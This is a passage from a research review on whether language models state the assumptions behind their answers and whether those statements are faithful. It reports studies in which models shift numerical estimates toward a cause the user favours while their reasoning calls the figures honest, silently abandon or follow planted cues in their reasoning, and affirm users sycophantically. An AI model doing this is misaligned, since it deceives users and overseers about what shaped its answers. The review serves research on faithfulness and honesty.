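Afane and colleagues reduced this trade-off with SPEC, a procedure that runs the same model in several roles. One copy lists the legal requirements, another marks each requirement as satisfied or unaddressed by the stated facts, and a third reviews the results before the system decides. With Sonnet 4.5, SPEC scored 89% on both kinds of case. When they merged the second and third roles, the score on incomplete cases fell to 70%, so the independent review seems to matter.

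These scores measure abstention more directly than disclosure, because a system gets credit for calling an incomplete case inconclusive even if it does not name the right missing fact. SPEC does give the official a list of the requirements that lack support, but the 89% figure does not measure how often those lists were correct.

### How reliable are the judges and the deletions?

Nearly all of these figures depend on another model's reading of the replies. The usual safeguard is to compare the judge's labels with a person's on a sample. Researchers report the result as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

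κ = (*a* − *e*)/(1 − *e*)

Here *a* is the observed agreement and *e* is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

A judge model can agree with a human rater on most responses without detecting any errors. Zhang and Coston's judge, Claude Opus 4.8, also checked whether each explanation accurately described the code. In one sample, it agreed with the human rater on 102 of 105 responses, or 97%. But it marked every explanation as accurate, so it missed all three that the human rater considered inaccurate. The agreement expected by chance was also 97%, which gives a kappa of zero. The judge did better at recognising named assumptions, with a kappa of 0.87 on the same sample, but only 0.67 on a later sample of 21 responses from Claude Sonnet 5.5.

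A judge's labels can agree closely with human labels and still not measure the right thing. In UNDERSPEC-DR, the judge's labels had a kappa of 0.92 with human labels on 192 responses, but the judge's prompt contained only the shortened query. If the deleted fact was the type of surgery and the agent stated an assumption about the date range, the judge could still label the run "Assume". The scoring for InsufficiencyBench's deficient queries is stronger here because the judge compares the reply with a list of the missing facts, though it still has to decide whether a stock phrase such as "laws vary by state" names the missing jurisdiction. No judge of this type can determine whether the model used the assumption it stated, which requires a different kind of experiment.

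Some artificial deletions don't remove anything that matters. After Wen and colleagues removed "moderate-to-severe" from a query about a skin condition, DR Tulu still covered the severe cases and kept its perfect score. Counting such a run as a failure to disclose would exaggerate the problem. Deletions can also be simpler than real gaps. Afane and colleagues point out that real claims contain vague statements, conflicting accounts and facts whose relevance is disputed.

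Wen and colleagues checked whether their deletions looked natural by asking GPT-4o to tell a generated query from the one a researcher had originally typed. GPT-4o was right 58% of the time in one run and 54% in another, which is close to guessing. This suggests the deletions look natural, but the evidence is limited because GPT-4o may be bad at the task and all the original queries came from three people.

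*LexPilot* (2026), an October study of Chinese civil cases, provides better evidence that low disclosure rates are not just a product of artificial deletions. When laypeople left essential details out of their consultations, three language models explicitly told them about the missing details in only 4.2% to 7.3% of cases. The models predicted a verdict outright in 34.4% to 41.3% of cases and gave generic advice that ignored the gap in another 19.7% to 32.0%. These rates are not directly comparable with the median recall of 0.44 in InsufficiencyBench, because recall measures the share of missing facts that a model identified and can rise with indiscriminate hedging.

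## Methods for making a model write its assumptions down

The simplest way to get more disclosures is to ask for them, for example by adding "list the assumptions you made" to the prompt. The model can write the list before the answer or after it. The order matters because each token depends only on the text that precedes it. If *q* is everything in the prompt, the two orders are:

- list first: p(list | *q*) × p(answer | *q*, list)
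- answer first: p(answer | *q*) × p(list | *q*, answer)

A model that lists its assumptions before answering can draw on the list as it writes the answer. For example, after writing "I don't know what the agreement says about notice", it may cover more than one case. If it writes the list after the answer, the list can only describe or defend that answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls the two orders explain-then-predict and predict-then-explain, and *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (2026) similarly distinguishes explanations that guide an answer from those that merely justify it.

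A controlled comparison suggests that writing an explanation first can have a large effect on a model's choice. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) gave three models the same 90 sets of prompts about affordable housing in three formats: a choice alone, a choice followed by a brief explanation, and an explanation followed by a choice. When the explanation came first, Qwen 2.5 14B (2024) made the same choice as it did without an explanation 79.4% of the time, Phi-4 14B (2024) 70.3% and Gemma 3 12B (2025) 64.7%. All three matched their choices without an explanation more often when the explanation came second. The prompts asked for opinions, so the experiment doesn't show whether writing first improves answers.

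*Lost in Interpretation* (2026) found that order had much less effect on which passages a model picks out as evidence. The sets chosen under the two orders had an average overlap of 0.87, where 1 means identical sets. The paper's explanation is that the instruction is already in the prompt, so it influences everything the model writes. The same applies to assumptions, since *q* includes the request for a list in both formulas. Asking for a list can therefore change the answer even if the list comes last. To find out what a model assumed in an answer written without that request, a user has to ask in a second message.

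In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) ran the closest test on questions with several valid answers. They had Qwen3-4B (2025) give up to five answers to each question about a passage, either directly or after analysing how a reader could understand the question. With the analysis, the model found every valid answer to 35.8% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 14.6% without it. On the clear questions, however, the share of its answers that were right dropped from 52.0% to 40.2%, because it offered more unnecessary alternatives.

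### Attaching a condition to each answer

A conditional answer puts the assumption and the answer in the same sentence. *CondAmbigQA* is a benchmark of 2,000 ambiguous questions built around this format. One question asks when the United States left the gold standard, and the answer depends on what "leave" means:

- 1933, if it means suspending convertibility at home
- 1968, if it means dropping the legal requirement for gold reserves
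- 1971, if it means ending convertibility for other countries

For each question, *CondAmbigQA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) supplies Wikipedia passages and a reference list of conditions, each with its answer and supporting passages. The model first extracts the conditions from the passages, then writes an answer for each. Another model scores the answers from 0 to 1 against the reference list. The table gives these scores for two of the eight models and the average for all eight.

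| What the model worked from | GPT-4o (2024) | Qwen2.5-7B (2024) | Average of eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The passages alone | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Conditions it wrote itself | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Reference conditions | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.39 |

The reported gain of 11.75% from self-written conditions is the difference between the first two averages in percentage points, a relative increase of about 60%. Part of the rise probably comes from the scoring, because the reference list usually has about two answers and a correct reply that gives only one of them counts as incomplete. GPT-4o had an advantage over the other models because it drafted the reference conditions, and the annotators accepted 40% of its drafts unchanged. On a related dataset without reference conditions, GPT-4o's gain was smaller, from 0.374 to 0.471.

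Four of the eight models gave about one answer too many per question. Li and colleagues included only ambiguous questions, so their results don't show how often a model would add needless conditions when a question is clear. They also warn that working out the conditions first makes replies slower, but they give no timings.

### Training a model to give several readings

Saparina and Lapata did test clear questions. Their prompt, *IntentPrompt*, tells a model to analyse the question and then give up to five interpretations, each with its answer, or a single one if the question is clear. *IntentRL* uses the same prompt and adds reinforcement learning, in which the model writes 16 replies to each training question and learns to favour those that earn the most reward. The reward pairs each answer in the reply with at most one reference answer, so repeating an answer earns nothing extra. If *S*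 is the total similarity of the best pairing, then:

- on an ambiguous question, reward = *S* / number of reference answers (recall)
- on a clear question, reward = *S* / number of answers given (precision)

If the tenancy question has two reference answers, "two months" and "one month", a reply that gives both and adds a wrong third answer scores 2/2 = 1. If the question were clear and only one of the three answers were right, the same reply would score 1/3.

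The model must decide how many answers to give without knowing which rule will apply. Suppose it is sure of one answer, and there is a probability *q* that the question has a second valid answer, which it could also give. Giving one answer scores *q*/2 + (1 − *q*) = 1 − *q*/2 on average, and giving two scores *q* + (1 − *q*)/2 = (1 + *q*)/2. Adding the second answer therefore raises the average score when *q* is above one half.

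The mix of training questions therefore matters. Only about 11% of the training questions in Abg-CoQA, the conversation dataset, were ambiguous, so Saparina and Lapata repeated those until they outnumbered the clear ones three to one. Without the repetition, the share of ambiguous questions for which the model found every answer fell from 61.0% to 15.5%, while the share of its answers to clear questions that were correct rose from 40.7% to 82.1%. Saparina and Lapata attribute the drop to easy questions dominating training, but the calculation also predicts a shift in this direction. A developer could adjust the mix to control how readily a model offers alternatives.

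Qwen3-4B was trained separately on two datasets, Abg-CoQA and Ambrosia. In Abg-CoQA, the model reads a passage and part of a conversation. After a question about when Bohemia ruled Silesia, "What other state ruled it?" could mean the state before Bohemia, the one after it or the one in the fourteenth century. In Ambrosia, the model turns a request into a database query. "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget" doesn't specify whether the budget applies to the horror films too. The similarity between two answers in Abg-CoQA is their word overlap. In Ambrosia, it is 1 if the two queries return the same results and 0 otherwise.

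The table compares IntentRL with IntentPrompt and *fine-tuning*, which here means training the model to imitate the reference answers. "All found" is the percentage of ambiguous questions for which the model gave every valid answer. "Right" is the percentage of its answers to clear questions that were correct.

| Method and model | Abg-CoQA: all found | Abg-CoQA: right | Ambrosia: all found | Ambrosia: right |
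|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntentPrompt, Qwen3-4B (2025) | 45.5 | 40.6 | 3.8 | 18.8 |
| IntentPrompt, Qwen3-235B (2025) | 45.5 | 42.1 | 18.3 | 57.8 |
| IntentPrompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | not tested | not tested | 14.5 | 51.8 |
| IntentPrompt, GPT-5.4 at high effort (2026) | not tested | not tested | 16.0 | 53.8 |
| Fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B | 20.3 | 70.6 | 58.8 | 74.7 |
| IntentRL, Qwen3-4B | 61.0 | 40.7 | 74.1 | 74.7 |

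IntentRL found more of the valid answers than any other method on both datasets. On Ambrosia, a small trained model did far better than GPT-5.4, but it had been trained on the dataset's own training questions, while GPT-5.4 was only prompted. AmbiQT is a fairer comparison because none of the models were trained on its database questions. IntentRL found every valid answer for 49.1% of them, compared with 38.2% for the prompted Qwen3-235B and 9.1% for fine-tuning.

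The results on clear questions are less encouraging. In Abg-CoQA, IntentRL's replies included the right answer to 90.9% of the clear questions, but only 40.7% of the answers it gave were right, which implies that it typically gave about two answers per clear question. The untrained model's figure was 40.6%, so training did not reduce the share of wrong answers. Saparina and Lapata argue that extra readings are better than a silent mistake when safety is at stake. That is reasonable for a request to delete files, but someone chatting about a passage would soon start skipping the alternatives.

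A version of IntentRL that gave only answers found all of them about as often, 61.8% of the time in Abg-CoQA and 71.8% in Ambrosia, so the gain did not depend on writing out the interpretations. Readers still need the interpretations to tell which answer goes with which meaning. The reward never scored them, so three annotators checked 172 pairs of interpretations and answers, and they judged that the interpretation fitted the answer in about 91% of their ratings. Some of the failures were empty disclosures, such as "The question is ambiguous" paired with the answer "Unknown". "Unknown" was correct for a few training questions, and the model had learned to overuse it.

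The method has two limits that matter for ordinary users. Five readings are not always enough, because about 7% of AmbigQA questions have more than five and one has 41. More importantly, in all the main tests the passage or database contains the possible readings, whereas a model answering a user's question about a tenancy has no list of the kinds of tenancy the user might have.

### An editable list of assumptions in code

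Code can reveal an assumption that prose would leave unclear, because anyone can run it and see which choice the model made. *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) calls an assumption implicit if the prompt does not state it, the code behaves as if it were true, and at least one alternative would also satisfy the prompt but make the code behave differently. For example, when asked to find two numbers in a list that add up to a target, GPT-4o wrote seven lines of code that return the numbers' positions instead of the numbers, and an empty list if no pair exists, although the prompt asked for neither.

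AssumptionMiner works in four steps:

1. A model writes the code.
2. A second call shows a model the prompt and the code, and asks it to name every decision that the prompt did not require, with a realistic alternative for each.
3. A program links each assumption to the lines of code that depend on it.
4. The developer confirms or changes an assumption, and the model rewrites only the linked lines.

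Wu says the list is produced jointly with the code, but step 2 comes after the code is finished, so the list cannot affect the code. Each assumption falls into one of six categories: input validation, data format, error policy, persistence (how the program stores data), performance and security.

Wu tested the list on 180 short programming tasks with 676 reference assumptions. A combination of two open models from 2024 reached an F1 of 0.816 when only the category had to match, and 0.66 when the description also had to match. GPT-4o scored 0.884 and 0.806 on the same measures, but it had written the reference list, and two developers checked only the 30 tasks that Wu designed for the study. Security, where mistakes do the most harm, was among the hardest categories, with F1 scores of about 0.5 for the individual models. One incorrect entry described login tokens as expiring after an hour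 when the code had no expiry at all, so a developer who trusted it would be worse off than with no list.

Preliminary tests on the 30 new tasks compared ways of asking a model for its assumptions. A plain request for a list reached an F1 of 0.41, and a prompt that had the model reason about the code before filling in a form reached 0.59. Asking the model which questions it would put to the developer before coding reached 0.37, because those questions concern what might matter rather than what the code does. Listing assumptions afterwards therefore describes a finished program better, though it cannot improve the program.

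Rewriting only the linked lines kept changes small but sometimes broke the program. The table shows the results when GPT-4o revised one assumption in each of the 180 programs. The size of a change ranges from 0 (identical code) to 1.

| Method | Size of change | Programs that still compiled | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssumptionMiner | 0.244 | 83.3% | 2.40 |
| Asking the model to edit the whole program | 0.306 | 100% | 1.46 |
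| Generating the program again | 0.549 | 100% | 1.61 |

Most of the failures occurred because one assumption depended on another. For instance, changing how a program scrambles stored passwords can break the code that reports a wrong password. Wu checked only that the programs compiled, not whether they did what the revised assumption required or whether the list helps developers.

### Resolving assumptions before the code exists

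HiddenLens, the system from which the earlier definition of hidden assumptions came, works on the written requirements and not on the finished code. It has six layers:

1. A small language model, BERT, flags words whose role in the sentence looks unsettled.
2. Llama 3.3 70B (2024) writes the assumption behind each word, the risk if it is wrong, and a question.
3. A classifier sorts the assumption into one of six categories, such as performance or security.
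4. Llama suggests three to five possible answers to the question.
5. An analyst picks one, types another, or asks for the question in plain English.
6. A program substitutes the chosen answer for the flagged word.

The first layer limits what the system can find. It flags every word that scores above 60% of the highest score in its sentence. The highest-scoring word always passes, so even a complete requirement gets at least one flag. But the layer cannot detect an assumption that no word hints at, even though the definition says hidden assumptions are exactly this kind.

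Singh and colleagues report an F1 of 0.79 for finding assumptions, compared with 0.62 for a plain prompt to the same model. Flagging words first accounted for only 0.03 of that gain. The rest came from adding examples to the prompt (0.72) and then adding worked reasoning to those examples (0.79), so a team could get most of the benefit from a better prompt. In the scoring, an assumption needed only moderate word overlap with a reference assumption to count as a match.

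Practitioners also rated the assumptions for relevance, clarity and usefulness, but Singh and colleagues do not report the ratings. Their sample output suggests that the last layer needs work. One rewritten hospital requirement is for administrators to "update at least 95% of staff schedules staff schedules regularly". A suggested answer such as "within 200 ms" carries a subtler risk, because it looks like a specification but the model made the number up. An analyst who clicks on it replaces one silent assumption with another that now has the analyst's approval.

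### A useful disclosure and twenty caveats

The tenancy question shows how much depends on which assumptions a model chooses to state. A good reply might read:

> You need to give two months' written notice if you are a private tenant in England and your agreement sets no shorter period. If the notice clause says one month, that is enough.

A model told to list all its assumptions might instead write:

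> You need to give two months' notice. This assumes that you are the tenant, the flat is a home, you live in it, it is in England, you rent privately, your tenancy is valid, you have a written agreement, the agreement is lawful, its notice period is standard, nobody else is on the tenancy, no court order applies, you have not already given notice, you are an adult, your rent is up to date, you pay monthly, you want to leave for good, a month means a calendar month, you can write to your landlord, the law has not changed, and no local rules apply.

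The clause that could save the tenant a month's rent is ninth in the list, and "standard" doesn't tell them what to look for.

F2 penalizes this list as lightly as it did the sixteen-item checklist. If the real gaps are the user's role, the country, the type of tenancy and the notice period, the list scores about 0.56, the same as a reply that named only the country and the notice period. The shorter reply would be more useful to most tenants.

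A disclosed assumption is useful when it is specific, the user can correct it, and the answer would change if it were false.

| Stated assumption | Specific | Changes the answer | User can correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Your agreement sets no shorter notice period | Yes | Yes, from two months to one | Yes, by reading the agreement |
| The flat is in England | Yes | Yes, if other rules apply there | Yes, at once |
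| A month means a calendar month | Yes | By a few days at most | Perhaps |
| No local rules apply | No | Unclear | No, because it names no rule |
| The law has not changed | No | Possibly | No, since the user came to the model for the law |

Prompts can include some of these tests. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) uses a prompt that accepts an assumption only if a knowledgeable person would give a different answer under it. The prompt also excludes obscure cases and instructs the model to return fewer assumptions rather than add filler. By contrast, *Don't \`Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026), a study of false premises in questions, uses a prompt stating that every statement contains at least one presupposition. That suits a search for errors, but a model that followed it when replying to users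 would add a caveat to every answer. The study also found that checking presuppositions poorly makes a model worse at answering questions in general.

To correct an assumption, however it is worded, the user has to know the fact or where to find it, and what would follow if the assumption were wrong. The good reply covers both by pointing to the notice clause and giving the answer for one month. AssumptionMiner's list of alternatives helps developers in a similar way. No user can simply confirm or correct some assumptions, such as the statistical ones that Zhang and Coston looked for in models' code. For these, a useful disclosure would describe what could make them fail.

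## Whether the stated assumption is the one the model used

A tenant who reads "assuming your agreement sets no shorter period, two months" will probably check the agreement, because the answer seems to depend on it. But the model may have produced "two months" as the most familiar answer and then added a plausible condition. It may also have relied on an unstated guess, such as that the user lives in England. *Faithfulness* is agreement between the assumption a model states and the one that shaped its answer. Disclosure rates don't measure faithfulness, because a judge who sees only the reply can't tell whether the stated assumption shaped the answer.

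### Reversing the premise

The basic test is to put the opposite of the stated assumption into the question and see whether the answer changes as the disclosure implies. For the tenancy reply, it works like this:

1. Ask the original question several times, each in a new conversation, and record the answers and the stated assumptions.
2. Choose some facts to add to the question, and write down in advance the answer that the disclosure implies for each.
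3. Add one fact at a time and ask each version as often as the original.
4. Compare the answers with the predictions.

| Sentence added to the question | Answer the disclosure implies | What a different answer would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| "My agreement sets no shorter period." | Two months | The model had been assuming something else |
| "My agreement asks for one month's notice." | One month | The answer doesn't depend on the stated assumption |
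| "My rent is £900 a month." | Two months | The answer depends on something the model didn't disclose |

Repeating the test guards against chance results. If a model answers "one month" in three out of ten replies regardless of what the question contains, a tester who runs the reversed version only once has a 30% chance of seeing the predicted change.

*Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should train models for consistency across related questions, and it gives the general form of both tests. If *f* is the model, *x* the question and *g* a change to the question, the rent sentence tests *invariance*, *f*(*g*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*), because the answer should stay the same. The one-month sentence tests *equivariance*, *f*(*g*(*x*)) = *g*′(*f*(*x*)), where *g*′ is the matching change to the answer. Both properties are relations between replies, so a single reply can't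 reveal a violation.

A model that passes gives the user true and useful information that a different agreement would change the answer. But passing doesn't show that the model took the agreement into account the first time. In the formula for how a model fills gaps, the test measures p(answer | question, premise) and leaves p(premise | question) unknown. The model may take the agreement into account only because it was mentioned.

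A failed test is ambiguous too. The model may not know that a shorter agreed period replaces the two months, or it may overlook the added sentence. The test also covers only the premises that somebody thought to vary, so it is better at exposing a stated assumption that the model didn't use than at finding one that it used but didn't state.

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model's reply can leave out a consideration that influenced its answer. The researchers asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user added that an estimate on one side of a threshold would send money to a good cause, and the researchers then switched which side helped the cause. About 90% of the estimates from Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) fell on the side that helped, compared with 58% for GPT-5.6 (2026); 50% would mean no influence. In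 one run, Claude Opus 4.6 lowered its estimate from 54 million to 36 million, just under the 40 million threshold, while its summarized reasoning kept describing the figures as honest. By contrast, Qwen3.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often disclosed that they were aiming for the good cause.

The influence here is a preference, not an inferred fact, but a user reading the estimate has the same problem. The researchers compared groups of replies, so they could estimate how many were biased but not which ones.

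### Asking a model what it assumes about the user

Some inferred premises concern what the user wants. Someone who asks "did I do something wrong?" may want an honest judgement or may want comfort, and a model that assumes the second will tend to say no. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, tested whether such assumptions explain *social sycophancy*, the tendency to affirm users excessively. They had models state their assumptions in two ways, each time just before replying:

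- In *open elicitation*, the model describes the user in three ways and gives each a probability. When a user felt left out of a friend's wedding, Llama 3.3 70B put 0.5 on a hurt person seeking validation, 0.3 on a confused one seeking an explanation and 0.2 on an angry one seeking empathy.
- In *structured elicitation*, the model gives a score from 0 to 1 on each of nine dimensions. Five are kinds of support from psychology: emotional support, companionship, belonging, information and practical help. The other four are whether the user is seeking validation, is right, knows more about the situation than the model, and wants objectivity.

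Three of the six datasets contain personal problems: 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 Reddit posts whose authors were in the wrong, and 800 messages about conflicts. The other three contain 7,283 trivia prompts, questions with false beliefs about cancer, and ordinary chatbot conversations for comparison. The models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, and eight models from 2024: GPT-4o, two Llama models and five sizes of Qwen2.5. The three smallest Qwen models could not reliably produce the required format.

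In samples of 500 prompts per dataset, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the open descriptions of people with personal problems. It appeared in 12% to 16% of responses on average, and in 28% of GPT-4o's and 27% of Gemini's responses to the Reddit posts. For trivia, "seeking confirmation" was among the most common phrases, at 15%. Other descriptions expressed the same idea as "seeking validation" in different words.

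Cheng and colleagues also asked people to judge the descriptions for 90 prompts. Each model ranked ten descriptions, and the raters picked the best of the first, fifth and tenth. They chose the model's favourite more than 40% of the time for every model, against 33% by chance, but the difference was significant only for GPT-4o and Gemini. The average accuracy rating of the chosen description was 4.3 out of 5 for GPT-4o and 3.7 for Gemini and Llama 3.3 70B. For the structured scores, the largest models reached an AUC of about 0.72 against human labels. (AUC is the chance that a prompt people rated high on a dimension gets a higher score than one they rated low, so 0.5 is guessing.)

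These ratings show that the descriptions are plausible, but they can't show faithfulness because the raters judged only whether a description fitted the user, not whether it had shaped the reply.

A model can also accurately state the assumption it used when that assumption is wrong. For 48 questions that hinted at a wish for reassurance, 94% of people's judgements were that the asker wanted reassurance or emotional support, but when people imagined putting the same questions to an AI system, 58% of judgements favoured that kind of support. The models' average validation-seeking scores were above 0.72. Cheng and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training on conversations between people.

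### From stated scores to internal states

The higher a model scored the user's desire for emotional support, the more emotionally validating its reply was, with an average rank correlation of 0.62. But the model had just written the score, so the written score could itself have influenced the reply. Asking for the scores sometimes made the replies more sycophantic than usual. A message from an upset user could also produce both a high score and a soothing reply without either causing the other.

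To get closer to the cause, Cheng and colleagues trained probes, as Liu and colleagues did for unanswerable maths problems. Theirs were *linear probes*, which predict a score as a weighted sum of the numbers in the internal state:

*ŷ* = **v** · **h** + *b*

Here **h** is the internal state at one layer, averaged over the tokens of the prompt, **v** is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. They trained 63 probes on Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. On prompts left out of training, the average AUC for separating high scores from low ones was 0.81 to 0.85 for the larger model and 0.72 to 0.81 for the smaller.

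This accuracy is weak evidence that a model's scores describe that model. Probes on the 70B model's internal state predicted Gemini's scores (0.81) and GPT-4o's (0.82) nearly as well as the model's own (0.85). The 8B model's own scores were the hardest to predict from its internal state. The probes seem to pick up features of the prompt that several models would score in the same way.

The weights **v** also define a direction, so the researchers could steer the two Llama models along it, as Du and Hu did with the impossibility direction. They added α**v** to the internal state, with α from −4 to 4, and a judge model rated the replies from 1 to 5 on three kinds of sycophancy. The researchers had predicted that six of the assumptions would increase sycophancy and three would reduce it.

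Strengthening the six assumptions made replies more emotionally validating and more indirect, meaning vaguer and less committed. Strengthening the assumptions that the user wanted information or practical help made replies less validating and slightly more willing to challenge the user's framing. Strengthening the third assumption in this group, that the user wanted objectivity, made replies more indirect, contrary to the prediction. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a model steered away from objectivity becomes more opinionated and therefore more direct. They left objectivity out of the pooled results, so those results fit the original prediction better than they would have with it included.

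The individual probes were less consistent than the averages. Steering with six of the seven validation-seeking probes significantly increased validation. On the 8B model, however, the correlation between steering with these probes and indirectness ranged from −0.96 to 1.00, depending on which model had supplied the scores, so probes with the same name evidently don't all detect the same thing. Steering had only weak effects on whether models accepted false claims about trivia or cancer.

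Steering is still stronger evidence than the correlation. It keeps the message fixed and changes only the internal state, so an upset message can't account for the difference between steered and unsteered replies. But steering doesn't establish what the direction represents. A direction fitted to "seeks emotional support" may partly encode emotional language, and adding it could make replies warmer without changing any assumption about the user. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this, as well as the possibility of an unidentified cause.

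Their most direct check on faithfulness, reported in an appendix, was to steer the models and ask for the assumptions again. If the stated scores reflect the internal state, they should move with the steering. The scores did so for 17 of the 27 probes on the 70B model but only 15 of the 36 on the 8B model.

Another check was to ask for the assumptions in a separate prompt, so that they could not influence the reply. This made no significant difference to how the scores changed over simulated 20-turn conversations. The stated assumptions are therefore fairly stable across prompts, but this doesn't show that the model uses them when it replies without being asked to state them. A model asked to describe its user will produce a description whether or not it used one in its answer.

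### A partial replication

*Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) repeated part of the work in October with Qwen3-32B (2025) and 300 advice queries. The model's descriptions included "seeking validation" for 27% of the queries, more than in the original study. The correlation between the model's stated beliefs and how validating its replies were was 0.31, half the earlier figure. The two correlations aren't strictly comparable, because the replication elicited only four of the nine dimensions and left out emotional support. It tested the elicitation but didn't test the steering or repeat the human ratings.

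Kumar and colleagues also trained copies of the model on invented documents about how people use AI. The correlation stayed positive (0.15 to 0.35) in three copies, whose documents described users as helpful to others, legitimately self-interested or focused on the task. It fell to about zero (−0.02) in a fourth, whose documents described users as exploitative. That copy gave the least sycophantic replies of all, although it was more inclined to score users as seeking validation.

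The same copy attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the others. Yet it was more helpful than the original model with requests that really were malicious, scoring 0.27 against 0.03 on a scale from refusal (0) to full assistance (1). Stated beliefs about the user can therefore predict behaviour well in one model and poorly in a closely related one.

### Testing the written reasoning

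Besides editing the question, as in the reversal test, a tester can edit the model's reasoning, where a reasoning model's assumptions often appear. For the tenancy question, the tester could insert "the agreement requires one month's notice, so one month is enough" into the reasoning and see whether the answer becomes one month.

Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, did this with 7,186 problems in seven areas, from code to legal decisions, and 12 open-weight reasoning models released in 2025. OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer to each problem. The researchers placed it at the start of the model's reasoning and let the model continue. They used only cases where the argument contradicted the model's usual position. A model counted as faithful if it met three conditions:

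- its original reasoning and answer agreed with each other
- its reasoning and answer after the insertion agreed too, or the model explained why it had changed course
- the insertion changed the position taken in the reasoning or the answer

The models failed in 49.7% of cases. Qwen3-32B was faithful in 73.3%, gpt-oss-120b in 27.5% and Magistral-Small in 26.1%. Averages were lowest for code (24.2%) and mathematics (28.1%) and highest for legal decisions (70.2%).

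Inconsistency before the insertion was comparatively rare, so the 49.7% is not the rate at which ordinary reasoning misrepresents an answer. Most failures came from models that abandoned the planted argument without saying so. Such a silent correction may give the user the right answer, but with an explanation that doesn't support it. A tenant who relied on the stated premise to check the answer would be checking a premise the model didn't use.

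Han and colleagues compared versions of two model families trained to imitate examples with versions that also went through reinforcement learning. Faithfulness fell from 60.1% to 46.3% in MiMo-7B and from 61.4% to 50.9% in Olmo-3-7B after reinforcement learning. They suggest that rewards for correct answers and proper format do not encourage a model to keep its reasoning and answer consistent.

If rewards can weaken faithfulness, a different reward might improve it. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) added cues to two-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one answer. One model answered the questions, and a second read its reasoning and predicted what the first would have answered without the cue. If the prediction was correct, the researchers trained the first model on its original reasoning. If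 not, they had the model rewrite its reasoning to admit the cue's influence and trained it on that version.

On a set of logic questions, the second model could identify 87% of gpt-oss-120b's (2025) cue-driven answers, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. On general-knowledge questions, a score combining detections and false alarms rose by about 35 points. Asking for faithful reasoning in the prompt helped much less.

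The training doesn't stop a model from following cues. In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat a husband's doughnut and suggests that it wasn't. The trained model reasons that it was wrong, writes that it will adjust its response to fit the user's view, and answers that it wasn't. Because the model discloses the adjustment, the user can discount the answer.

Two results give reason to doubt that the method would work as well for inferred premises. It barely helped with cues against an answer, raising Qwen3-235B's score from 53% to 57%, compared with 34% to 72% for cues in favour. When Hase and Potts replaced the cues with varied changes to the question, the gain was only about two points. Unlike a cue, the tenant's country is not written in the prompt for the model to cite.

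### Facts inferred about the person

Models also infer who the user is. *DAIQ* (2025), an audit of models that infer demographic attributes from questions alone, warns that these inferences can build up into profiles that users can't inspect or correct. Some of its comparisons amount to a reversal test for gender. In some examples, the answer to a question that didn't state the user's gender was closer to the answer for a man than to the answer for a woman. A tester could check for assumptions about place in the same way, by adding "I live in Scotland" to the tenancy question to see whether the model had assumed England.

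Because users rarely see these inferences, researchers have tried to read them from models' internal states. In 2024, Yida Chen and colleagues trained probes on Llama-2-Chat-13B (2023) that identified a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a conversation with 94% to 98% accuracy. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained a simple classifier on short strings of words and letters from the same conversations to check how much of that accuracy required a language model.

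| Attribute | Probe on the internal state | Wording alone |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Gender | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Education | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The users in these conversations were role-played, and their wording revealed who they were meant to be. The probes show that the model's internal state contained this information, which is almost inevitable if the text contains it, but they don't show that the model had drawn a conclusion about the user or used it in a reply.

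A model may respond more to how a prompt is worded than to who wrote it. *It's How You Ask* (2026) trained probes on prompts that varied both a gender-associated style of phrasing and the name in the sign-off. The probes identified the style with over 97% accuracy but the gender of the name with at most 72%, where guessing gives 50%. If a model answers differently because of the phrasing, a disclosure such as "I assumed you are a woman" could give the wrong reason.

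*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traced individual neurons behind a model's inference about a user's gender. After the user said they liked the gym and heavy weights, the model had to fill in the gender field of a Wikipedia-style profile, and it wrote "Male". Because the profile required a gender, this doesn't establish that the model would have inferred one while recommending a training plan.

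*Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation Transluce, addresses more directly whether a model uses its assumptions. The researchers trained decoders to extract a model's beliefs about its user from its internal state. The decoders recovered these beliefs better than asking the model did, and they also predicted how its behaviour would change when the researchers edited that state. If this holds for everyday conversations, such decoders could find inferred premises that the model's own disclosures omit.

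Checking a stated assumption requires cases where the true one is known. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) creates such cases by training a model to assume that its user is a man or a woman without teaching it to say so. An auditing model then receives descriptions of the internal features active at the user's pronouns and has to name the assumed gender. Nobody has an answer key for the assumptions a model picks up in ordinary training.

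## Asking a clarifying question instead

A clarifying question removes part of the faithfulness problem, since the model doesn't have to infer a fact that the user supplies. But the user waits a turn longer for an answer, and the model has to work out which fact to ask for.

### History: from search engines to GPT-3

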